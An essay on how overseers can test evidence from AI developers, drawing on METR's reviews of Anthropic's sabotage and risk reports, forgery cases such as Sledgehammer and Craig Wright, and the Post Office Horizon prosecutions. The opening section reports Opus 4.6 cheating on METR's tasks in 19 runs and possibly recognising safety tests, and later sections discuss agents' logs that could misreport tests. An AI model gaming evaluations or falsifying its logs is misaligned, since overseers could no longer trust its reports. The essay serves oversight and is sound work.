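In its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions was very low but not negligible. METR could read the whole report, including five passages left out of the public version. It also saw a draft of an internal Anthropic review and got replies to more than two dozen questions. METR told readers that the omitted passages had little influence on its conclusions, something they could not have worked out from the public version.

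METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought parts of the argument were weak. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios to look for dangerous goals, and METR expected that the model could recognise many of them as tests. Good behaviour in such tests is weak evidence unless somebody measures how often the model recognises them and how that affects its behaviour. METR had also counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had used different software and detection procedures for the two. METR was unsure whether to accept Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's assessment.

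METR was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not choose how its customers used the model or what they reported, so it had much less chance to select this evidence than the contents of its own report.

The weakest item was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software. At first, three said that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic asked employees whose answers implied more risk to clarify, and reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher. Because Anthropic followed up only on those answers, any employee who had underestimated the risk would have gone uncorrected.

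METR wrote in its review of the sabotage report that all five had changed their answers. Anthropic later relied on the same survey in a broader risk report, and while reviewing that report, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) says that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. METR's earlier account was therefore also wrong. Any reviewer who sees only a developer's summary of its data risks repeating the developer's errors.

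METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found further problems once METR had the survey questions. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen employees could all have given that answer while putting the chance at 40%. The survey's opening line described it as a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the key table referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think the follow-up had put strong pressure on anyone, but again it had seen only summaries.

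This evidence would have been easy to improve, because a survey with a "below 1%" option would have taken almost no extra effort. METR said that if it had only the original report to rely on, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating research in any key field. The conclusion was probably right, even though the developer's evidence did not establish it.

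METR wrote two reviews of each report. The second review of the broader report accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic revised the sabotage report in response to METR's questions and first review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its second review. Someone who read only the revised report would see a stronger argument, partly because an outsider had already found some of the weak points. METR (2026) recommends reading the first review, which covers the report as METR originally received it. An overseer who receives a polished safety case can ask for the earlier drafts and the objections to them.

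Anthropic could have blocked publication of any of these reviews. It still had that power in October 2026 over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic made no redactions. But a veto power is a selection rule even if the company never uses it, because readers would not see a blocked review and so can't tell how many there were.

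METR had much more access for two documents it published in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say so, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

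SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this trust is misplaced. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's criticisms of the survey are evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it receives, but they don't answer the complaint about authority, since Anthropic decided what METR could see. For an industry-wide pilot in early 2026, METR obtained agreements that gave the participating companies no right to approve its report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

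## Testing documents against facts a forger could not control

METR trusted the public's experience of Anthropic's models more than Anthropic's own survey, partly because the company had less control over what customers found. The same preference helps when checking any set of documents for forgery. A forger can make the documents agree with one another and with the story they support, but can't control when a software company released a font, what another firm's records show, or where the supposed author was on the date given.

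Suppose 99% of forged documents fit the story closely, but only 90% of genuine ones do, because real work leaves loose ends. A close fit is then slightly more likely in a forgery, so it shouldn't reassure an overseer. An anachronism, meaning a reference to something that didn't exist on the document's stated date, is far more informative. If 0.1% of genuine documents contain an anachronism, because somebody misdated them or saved them again later, and 30% of forged documents do, an anachronism is 300 times as likely in a forgery.

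The absence of anachronisms is much weaker evidence that a document is genuine. With the same figures, 99.9% of genuine documents and 70% of forged ones would have none, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.4. Agreement with outside facts is strong evidence only when a forger would probably have got those facts wrong or could not have arranged them.

### The Sledgehammer plans

In 2010 the Turkish newspaper *Taraf* published what it presented as plans for a military coup, code-named Sledgehammer (*Balyoz* in Turkish). Officers had supposedly drawn them up in 2002 and 2003. The case grew to 365 defendants, with Çetin Doğan, a retired general, as the lead defendant. They described the case in a petition to a United Nations working group, *Operation Sledgehammer Defendants v Government of Turkey* (2012).

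The defendants said that a forger had bundled the plans with genuine military papers and recordings of a real seminar to make the plans more believable, according to *New evidence of forgery in the Sledgehammer case* (2012), on the blog Balyoz Davası ve Gerçekler. Doğan's daughter, Pınar Doğan, and her husband, the economist Dani Rodrik, ran the blog. If the defendants were right, most of the bundle could have passed any test of authenticity, which would have shown only that the forger had access to army files.

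Problems with the plans emerged within days. Rodrik recalls in *Plot Against the Generals* that the main document mentioned government measures introduced only years later, and that the officers intended to work with an organisation founded in 2006. Rodrik's *Did Microsoft steal its fonts from the Turkish army?* (2012) reports that some defendants proved they were abroad when they supposedly wrote the documents. The National Interest's *A Turkish Tragedy* adds that some orders broke the chain of command. This is weaker evidence of forgery, since real plotters might also ignore the chain of command.

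The defence did not receive digital copies of the CDs until nearly two years after prosecutors had them. In February 2012 Doğan's lawyer hired Arsenal Consulting, an American computer forensics firm, to examine three of the CDs. Arsenal's *Preliminary Report* (2012) identified 67 Microsoft Office documents that referred to the font Calibri. According to their metadata, the documents were last saved in 2002 or 2003, but Microsoft first released Calibri to the public in mid-2006, in a test version of Office 2007. A forger could easily have missed the reference, because Calibri was that program's default font and a document could refer to it even if none of the visible text used it.

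Nine PowerPoint files also contained 6,274 references to technical definitions from late 2006, which used a web domain first registered in October 2005. All 76 files were on two CDs with creation dates in March 2003. Each CD was written in a single session, so nobody could have added files later.

One person re-saving an old collection in Office 2007 could have left traces in all 76 files, so they don't count as 76 independent signs of forgery. But re-saving would normally have updated the dates, and it could not have put the new versions on a CD burned in 2003. It also doesn't explain the organisation founded in 2006. Early access to a test version of Office doesn't explain the files either, because the web domain didn't exist in 2003. Arsenal was working for the defence, but anyone with a copy of the files can check its main finding by searching them for the word "Calibri", as its report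 explains.

### Why the first courts accepted the plans

The trial court convicted hundreds of defendants anyway. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Balyoz case not fabricated, court announces*, the court held that all the digital evidence was authentic. It reasoned that a document burned to a CD in 2003 would look different if someone used it on a computer running Office 2007. The document might look different on the screen, but opening a file from a finished CD doesn't change the data on the CD, and Arsenal had examined an exact copy of those data.

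Others who believed in the plot suggested that the officers had updated their plans over the years. Balyoz Davası ve Gerçekler's *When no amount of evidence will shake the faith* (2012) replied that the main plan contained a reference to Calibri even though, according to its metadata, nobody had saved it after 2 December 2002. If somebody updated it after 2006, its date is false, and that date was the evidence that officers had written it in 2002.

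The court also did not hear Hilmi Özkök, chief of the general staff at the time of the alleged plot, or Aytaç Yalman, who had commanded the land forces. A forger could not have shaped their testimony. The president of the Constitutional Court later discussed this omission with a newspaper columnist, Akyol, in *Retrial 'only way to correct,' top judge says on key ruling*. The national bar association, Türkiye Barolar Birliği, complained in *Kamuoyunda “Balyoz Davası” Olarak Bilinen Çok Sanıklı Davada* (2014) that the trial court had not answered objections to the evidence or clearly explained why it convicted each defendant.

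An appeal court upheld 237 of the convictions, according to Bianet's *25 released in Sledgehammer case*. On 18 June 2014, the Constitutional Court of Turkey ruled on the convicted officers' complaints in *Sencer Başat and others* (2014). It found unanimously that the handling of digital data and testimony had violated their rights, and it required a retrial, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top Turkish court paves way for retrial of Balyoz coup case convicts*.

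At the retrial, experts reported that someone had added files to another piece of evidence, a hard disk, after 28 July 2009, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Key evidence in Turkey’s Balyoz coup case fabricated*. In March 2015 the court acquitted all 236 defendants. In its written reasons, the court called the digital evidence "definitely fabricated", according to Daily Sabah's *Evidence Gülenist figure Baransu presented in coup plot case ‘definitely fabricated’* (2015).

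Yargıtay (2021), Turkey's highest appeal court for criminal cases, overturned some of the acquittals. It later upheld prison sentences for Doğan and five other retired officers, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkey’s top appeals court upholds sentences of 6 retired officers*. Proving that the plans were forged removes them as evidence of a plot, but it doesn't establish what the officers said at the seminar, which did take place.

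### Craig Wright's documents

Craig Wright, a computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of the digital currency Bitcoin. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA) asked the High Court in London to declare that he was not. Satoshi released the Bitcoin White Paper, which describes how the system works, on 31 October 2008. Genuine drafts from before that date would have strongly supported Wright's claim.

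The High Court of Justice's *COPA v Wright Judgment* (2024) records that Wright disclosed 4,090 documents in early March 2023, another 423 later that month, and more in many later rounds. He named 107 as the ones he mainly relied on. Nearly all of this apparent corroboration came from Wright himself, who had an interest in the result.

COPA's forensic expert, Madden, answered with a report of about 970 pages, the first of six. Wright's own experts came to agree with nearly all his conclusions. The judge, Mr Justice Mellor, limited how many forgery allegations COPA could pursue, to keep the trial manageable. The High Court of Justice's *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024), an appendix to the judgment, records that he found all of those allegations proved and Wright responsible for every forgery.

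Many of the tests compared a document with records that Wright did not control:

| What Wright produced | What outside evidence showed |
|---|---|
| A paper in Microsoft Word, dated June 2007 | Microsoft released that version of Word in September 2007 |
| The term "UTXO" in the same paper | A Bitcoin developer testified that he first saw the term in June 2012 |
| An article on network security, supposedly from 2007 | The editing software came with a May 2020 Windows update |
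| A journal article with a 2008 date from the online library JSTOR | An otherwise identical copy had a 2015 date, and JSTOR used a different footer in 2008 |

Wright explained the first item by saying he had belonged to a Microsoft programme that gave developers early access to software. Developers do sometimes get early access, so a release date is not always the earliest date someone could have used a version. But he offered no evidence that he had been in the programme or that it had provided this version early. Early access to Word also wouldn't explain why the same paper contained a term from about 2012.

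He had also promised to prove his claim with bank records. In 2019 he said he couldn't alter them because the bank kept its own copies. The records would have been a good test if they had come from the bank, but he sent a colleague two screenshots that appeared to show a payment from August 2008 to the company that had registered Satoshi's web address. Experts on both sides concluded that someone had taken the screenshots in 2018, when it was no longer possible to access records from 2008. Whoever makes a picture of an outside record can alter what it shows, so an overseer should get the record directly from whoever holds it.

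### How the forgeries changed after the first report

Soon after receiving Madden's first report in September 2023, Wright said he had found an old hard drive in a drawer. The drive held a copy of a computer, which he presented as unchanged since 31 October 2007. If so, 95 of the 97 documents he selected from the drive were written before either the White Paper or the Bitcoin software was released.

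Experts on both sides found that someone had edited the copy between 17 and 19 September 2023. The editor had set the computer's clock back to 2007, but Windows had recorded which user account created each file. The original account had created more than 99% of the user documents, over 165,000 files. Another account had added 71 of Wright's new documents, including all those that supported his claim.

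Madden also recovered a deleted earlier version of the copy, in which some documents differed slightly. In one, the editor had replaced the date of a 2016 paper with a question mark. In another, "the original Bitcoin White Paper" had become "the proposed Timecoin system". A reader who saw only the final versions would not have found those anachronisms.

The new documents also offered less to examine. All but one were in formats that store little or no metadata, such as plain text, which Wright's first disclosure had not contained. COPA argued that he had chosen these formats after seeing how Madden had exposed the earlier documents.

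Wright's other new evidence was a set of files in LaTeX, a system that produces formatted documents from typed code. He said the files would generate an exact replica of the White Paper and that reconstructing them from the published version was practically impossible. The document they produced was visibly different from the White Paper. The files also used features that did not exist in 2008, including a drawing library released in 2013. Experts on both sides agreed that Satoshi had written the White Paper in another program, OpenOffice.

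Wright's lawyers suggested that he could have written some of the missing features himself in 2008. COPA's LaTeX expert accepted that he could have written one of them, but said it would have taken weeks. Wright's files used that feature only to print a single Greek letter in Times New Roman, the font the White Paper uses in all its formulae. The judge found it unbelievable that Satoshi would have spent weeks on one letter.

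The files were in Wright's account with Overleaf, an online editing service that keeps its own history of changes. That history showed days of edits in November 2023, just before he handed the files over. He said he had made the edits while demonstrating the files to his solicitors, but their records of the meetings contradicted this. The judge thought Wright had believed that Overleaf kept little or no history.

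### When one forgery counts against another document

Wright's lawyers urged the judge not to find forgery merely because a document contained fonts, timestamps or software versions from after its stated date. The judge replied that he had not done so. He accepted that Wright's unusual computer systems could explain one or two of the anomalies, such as very long editing times, but not the rest.

The hardest case was a page of handwritten minutes, supposedly from August 2007. The notepad's manufacturer said it had created the design in 2009 and first shipped the pad in 2012. On the last day of the trial, Wright's lawyers produced a printout of an archived web page that suggested a shop was selling the pad in 2009. The judge assumed in Wright's favor that the pad was available by the end of 2008.

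He said that it might have been unsafe to call the minutes a forgery if they had stood alone, but he concluded that they were forged in light of Wright's other forgeries. He also thought their content was implausible, because they predicted the month of the White Paper's release more than a year in advance.

The other forgeries raised the prior probability that the minutes were forged. Suppose the oddities in the minutes are three times as likely in a forgery as in a genuine document. If the chance of forgery was 50% beforehand, the oddities raise it to 75%, but if the other findings had already raised it to 95%, the oddities raise it to about 98%. This reasoning is sound if the earlier findings rest on their own evidence, as those about the drive and the Overleaf files did. The minutes can't then be used to support those findings, because that would count the same evidence twice. The judge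 also recognised that Wright's technical excuses for some documents would have carried more weight if several of his others had turned out to be genuine.

### A test that only Satoshi could pass

Most of these tests could expose a forgery but could not have proved Wright's claim, whereas a digital signature could have. Each early Bitcoin account has a private key, a secret number used to sign messages, and anyone can check a signature without seeing the key. If COPA had chosen a new message and Wright had signed it with a key known to be Satoshi's, that would have been powerful evidence, because an impostor without the key would have almost no chance of producing a valid signature.

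The message has to be new because an impostor could copy an old one and its signature. COPA's expert Meiklejohn added that whoever checks the signature must also be able to trust the software and computer used for the check. Even a valid signature would show only that Wright had the key, not how he got it. His failure to produce a valid signature was weaker evidence against him because people lose keys, but the judge thought the real Satoshi would not have lost all of them.

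After closing arguments in March 2024, the judge declared that Wright was not Satoshi. The forgeries were one of his reasons. Wright had also made mistakes about Bitcoin that the judge thought Satoshi would not have made, and had shown that he knew nothing beyond what he could have learned from public sources.

### The Bhima Koregaon computers

In the Bhima Koregaon case, named after an Indian town where violence broke out in January 2018, the alleged forger worked on the suspects' own computers at the time in question. Police seized activist Rona Wilson's laptop in April 2018 and said files on it were evidence of a conspiracy against the state.

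Arsenal also examined the laptop and concluded that an attacker had used malware called NetWire to spy on Wilson and plant ten incriminating letters, according to ThePrint's *Bhima Koregaon suspect’s laptop was hacked to plant evidence, US firm claims*. A second report identified 22 more planted files, which nobody using the laptop directly had created or opened, according to Jalihal, writing for The Reporters' Collective. A third reached a similar conclusion about the computer of another defendant, Surendra Gadling, according to The Register (2021).

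India's National Investigation Agency rejected the first report as a "distortion of facts". NewsClick's *Forensic Report Finds Malware Use to Plant Evidence Against Jailed Activists* quotes an agency official as saying that a state forensic laboratory in Pune had found nothing to suggest that anyone had planted evidence. How much the laboratory's finding counts against Arsenal depends on whether the laboratory would have noticed the malware. According to The Wire, Arsenal had to write its own software to find and decrypt NetWire's activity logs, and it recovered logs from 57 days. A laboratory that did not look for such logs could have found nothing even if the attack had happened.

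In 2021 the case had still not come to trial. Fifteen of the sixteen people arrested were in jail, and the other was out on bail.

### Which checks a better forger would defeat

The time it took to expose the files varied widely. In the Sledgehammer case, critics noticed the anachronistic names within days, but the font evidence came after about two years and the acquittals after five. Madden's first report came six months after Wright's first disclosure, and the judge's decision came six months after that. In the Indian case, nearly three years passed between the seizure of Wilson's laptop and Arsenal's first report. Access to the digital evidence explains much of the difference. The Turkish defendants waited nearly two years for digital copies, while the English court ordered Wright to hand over a full copy of his drive.

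A forger who knew the period better would have left out the organisation founded in 2006 and the term "UTXO". One who used an old computer with its original software would also have avoided the later fonts and version numbers. AI models make the first precaution easier because they can check a draft for later names and terms in minutes. An overseer should therefore treat the absence of anachronisms as weaker evidence that a document is genuine.

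Neither precaution would have changed the records that other people held. Defendants would still have been abroad on the relevant days, and Overleaf would still have had its history of Wright's edits. But in the Indian case, even perfect agreement on dates would have been weak evidence that the files were genuine, because an attacker who plants files at the right time leaves no anachronisms. Investigators then need evidence of how the files arrived, and an attacker who had erased the malware's logs would have been much harder to detect.

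An overseer reviewing an AI test can make similar checks. If a log dated March lists a software version released in May, either the date is wrong or someone changed the log later. A bill obtained directly from the cloud provider can show whether the developer used enough computing time to run as many tests as it reports. Some of these discrepancies will have innocent causes, such as a clock set to the wrong year or a script that rewrote old logs in a new format.

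Wright changed his methods after reading Madden's first report, and was caught largely because the court obtained a full copy of the drive and Overleaf's history. An overseer should therefore secure complete copies, and ask outside parties to preserve their records, before telling the developer what showed the first documents to be forged.

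## What authenticating a digital record proves

A complete copy of a developer's records is useful only if the overseer can later show that nobody has changed it. Investigators have good methods for showing this, but an unchanged record can still be false.

An AI agent's log might contain the line "14:02, ran all 40 tests, 40 passed." Before relying on it, the overseer has to check whether this is the log from the test machine and not another file with the same name, whether anyone has changed it since the machine stored it, whether the logging software was working properly at 14:02, and whether the agent really ran all 40 tests and passed them.

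Suppose the overseer is 99% sure of the first point, 99% sure of the second if the first holds, 95% sure of the third if both hold, and 90% sure of the fourth if all the others do. The chance that all four hold is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 84%. Perfect proof that the file is the right one and that nobody has altered it would raise that chance only to 85.5%. If independent evidence of the tests instead raised the last figure from 90% to 99%, the chance would be about 92%.

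### Hashes, append-only logs and custody

A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a number usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If an investigator hashes a log on the day of capture and gets the same number a year later, the log has not changed.

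A matching hash shows that a log is unchanged only if the investigator kept the first hash where someone editing the log couldn't also replace it. Even then, it shows only that the log hasn't changed since the first hash was calculated. Craig Wright's drive, supposedly from 2007, contained forgeries made between 17 and 19 September 2023, and a hash taken on 20 September would have matched ever since.

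People and programs can add entries to an append-only log but cannot change or remove them. A common way to enforce this is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who alters entry 400 in a log of 1,000 must then recalculate the hashes from that entry onwards, or the chain will break. A computer can do this in well under a second, so the chain protects the log only if an outsider holds one of the hashes. If an auditor has noted the hash of entry 500, a change to entry 400 will show up, but a change to entry 600 will not. The operator can therefore still rewrite anything it has added since the auditor last noted a hash. It could also keep two versions of the log and show each to a different overseer, and the overseers would find out only by comparing their hashes.

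A chain of custody is a list of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, when they held it, and what they did to it. It shows who had an opportunity to alter the evidence, if the people on the list told the truth. It usually begins when an investigator seizes or copies the item. In the Bhima Koregaon case, evidence was allegedly planted on the laptop before the police seized it, so a flawless chain of custody from then on would not disprove the allegation.

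None of these methods can show that the first entry was true, because all of them compare a record with an earlier state of the same record. They also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. To find one, an overseer needs a source outside the record, such as the test machine's own count of the programs it ran.

### How American courts separate the questions

American federal courts deal with authenticity and truth under different rules. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a record must produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the record is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the record genuine. A judge who suspects that an email is forged should normally still rule that it meets this standard if a reasonable juror could disagree. The other side can then challenge the email before the jury.

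| Rule | What the party offering the record shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 901(a) | Enough for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims | Whether it is genuine and whether its content is true |
| 901(b)(9) | That the process or system behind the record produces accurate results | Whether it did so this time, from correct inputs |
| 902(13) | The same, through a qualified person's written certificate instead of live testimony | Whether the output is reliable enough to use |
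| 902(14) | Through a certificate, that a copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes | Whether the original was true |
| 803(6) | That a business routinely made such records, at or near the time, from someone with knowledge | Whether the source or circumstances make this one untrustworthy |

Rule 901(b)(9) mixes two of the four questions by treating a machine's accuracy as a way to prove that a record is authentic. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, has called for its repeal. The committee that drafts the rules agreed that it was an odd fit but hesitated to remove it, partly because courts might need it for simple devices such as electronic scales.

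*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay published in 2026, found nineteen federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that mentioned the rule. Almost all were about phones, computers, GPS and similar electronics. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in only two. Some courts had demanded proof of accuracy when the only issue was authenticity. One court in Mississippi held that data on a delivery truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

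An overseer is more likely to make the opposite mistake and treat a certificate of authenticity as proof of what happened. The committee that wrote Rule 902(13) warned in its note that a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable" (quoted in Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

### Palmer v. Hoffman and records made for litigation

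Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of its content. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for routine business records, partly because a business depends on them and so has a motive to keep them accurate. A company with errors in its payroll records, for example, would pay people the wrong wages.

In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway tried to use this exception after a collision at a level crossing. The train's driver had given a railway manager a signed statement two days after the accident, but died before the trial. The railway offered the statement as a business record, arguing that it took such statements routinely. The Supreme Court upheld the trial court's decision to exclude it. The Court reasoned that payrolls and bills help to run a railway, but accident reports were used mainly "in litigating, not in railroading".

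Under the modern rule, the opposing party can keep out a routine record by showing that its source or method of preparation indicates a lack of trustworthiness.

The same distinction is useful in AI oversight. A developer's engineers rely on logs to detect failing servers, so they have a reason to keep those logs accurate. An account of an incident that the developer writes for a regulator is more like the driver's statement, even if the developer writes such accounts routinely. It also matters whether a statement serves its author's interests. The driver's statement would have been easier to believe if he had admitted to speeding, because neither he nor his employer had anything to gain from that admission.

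Furman, the judge who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, explains why the rules on hearsay and expert testimony may not cover AI output. The usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement. Nobody can cross-examine an AI process, so the hearsay rule probably does not apply. The rule on expert testimony may not apply either if no human expert testifies. A party might then put a program's conclusion before a jury after showing little more than that the program produced it.

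### The proposed rules on AI evidence

The committee drafted Rule 707 to close that gap. It would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence from someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. The party would have to show that the output was more likely than not based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

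The committee released the first version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It covered all "machine-generated evidence", which most commenters thought too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only AI, require an expert in all but exceptional cases, and make parties give notice. Instead of publishing the new version, it decided to first ask technical experts whether any rule was needed. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

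The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with generative AI. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party that called a recording a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that it was one. The party offering the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. Testimony from an honest witness who recognises the voice would not normally be enough, because a good deepfake could fool the witness.

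Without the first step, anyone could force an opponent to defend every genuine video. Lawyers call the advantage that liars gain from general distrust the "liar's dividend". Furman cites *United States v. Peterson*, a 2019 case in which an appeal court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence show how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. By the same test, an agent's write access to a particular log from 13:50 gives an overseer a reason to investigate, but the fact that logs in general can be faked does not.

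The committee is keeping the deepfake rule in reserve because courts have reported few cases. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) puts the figure at 15 of 931 judges surveyed, or 1.6%. This is weak evidence that deepfakes are rare in court, because judges can count only the fakes that somebody challenged. OpenAI warns that courts may have no reliable way to recognise a deepfake, so some could pass unnoticed.

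LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October 2026 symposium for experts on whether either rule was needed and how to make it workable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, the rule could not take effect before December 2029.

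### The English presumption that computers work

England and Wales once had a stricter rule for computer records than the American one. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced document inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

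In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. The commission argued that most computer errors were either obvious or came from people entering the wrong data, which section 69 did nothing to prevent. It also pointed out that someone who receives a printout from another company can't vouch for that company's computer. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000. Green (2023) writes in *Computer says guilty* that the repeal revived an older presumption that a computer was working properly, so the defendant had to show that it was not.

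A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to have the necessary evidence without access to the system. The organisation that controls the system is often the one making the accusation.

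The presumption also has a statistical weakness. Most computers work properly most of the time, but courts don't see a random sample of what computers produce. Suppose 10,000 shops balance their accounts every month on the same software, which makes 120,000 sets of accounts a year. The software creates a false shortfall in one set in 2,000, and theft causes a real shortfall equally often. Each year there will be about 60 false shortfalls and 60 real ones, so half the shortfalls that reach an investigator will be software errors, even though 99.95% of the accounts are free of this fault.

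### The Post Office Horizon case

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches were mostly self-employed, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster and often prosecuted. *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (Biles, 2025) links Horizon's failures to more than 700 prosecutions.

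The evidence against a sub-postmaster could look very consistent because the branch's figures, Fujitsu's central records and the accounts the sub-postmaster had signed all came from Horizon and matched. Sub-postmasters had to accept Horizon's figures before they could begin the next trading period, so their signatures did not independently confirm the figures. Some who signed for cash they did not have were then convicted of false accounting. An auditor's cash count was independent, but it pointed to theft only when somebody compared it with Horizon's total.

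Fujitsu's staff gave evidence that they checked archived Horizon data for tampering by using checksums, which work much like hashes, and by looking for gaps in the numbering of transactions. Those checks could not catch an error that Horizon had made before the data reached the archive. In 2015 a screen froze at Dalmellington, in Scotland, while a sub-postmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash. Each time she pressed enter, Horizon recorded the transfer again. This produced four genuine Horizon records, three of them for transfers that had not happened, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

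In October 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who had run a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She went to prison while pregnant. Her expert had suggested ways Horizon might have gone wrong, but had only limited access to its data. Shortly before the trial, a Post Office lawyer had received a Fujitsu engineer's note about a newly discovered bug that had produced false figures at dozens of branches, but Misra's lawyers did not get it. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than hers, so it could not have caused her shortfall, but the note would have helped her challenge the claim that the system was robust.

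In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants together achieved what no single defendant had managed. The Post Office had at first disputed that Fujitsu's internal records of known errors existed, but the claimants' expert obtained them. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", and that bugs in the system had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. This further undermined the prosecution evidence, because someone else could have altered the accounts.

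The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew. Reviewing the rest one at a time would have taken years, so Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. On 24 May 2024, the Act quashed whole categories of conviction in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, including theft, fraud and false accounting at branches that used Horizon. Scotland passed a similar law. Ministers accepted that the Act might clear some people who had really stolen money. By then it was often impossible to tell from Horizon's records who had stolen and who had not.

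Section 69 might not have prevented all this. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's computerised tills, because the law did not require a computer expert. Fujitsu's staff were already telling courts that Horizon was reliable, so they could probably have satisfied the section. Section 69 would at least have put the burden of proof on the side that had access to the system.

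### After the 2025 call for evidence

The 2024 Act dealt with the convictions but left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The ministry suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as emails and photographs. It put breathalyser readings in the second group, although a breathalyser calculates its result. An AI transcript would belong to both groups, since one program captures text that another has generated.

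PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, replied that sub-postmasters had no real way to rebut the presumption, and recommended moving the burden. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* also called for urgent reform. It cited a bug in the courts' own computer system that had made evidence disappear or appear lost, and said officials had covered it up.

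The call closed in April 2025. In February 2026 JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) briefed members of Parliament on an amendment that would set admissibility requirements for computer evidence. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quoted the minister Lord Stockwood as saying work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reports that a redrafted amendment to remove the presumption came before the House of Lords on 10 March, and that the Conservative peer Lord Keen supported it.

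Peers' questions that day suggested that the government would change court procedure but keep the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how someone accused because of a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. In September 2026, seventeen months after the call closed, the ministry's page for the call still showed no outcome.

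### What an AI overseer can borrow

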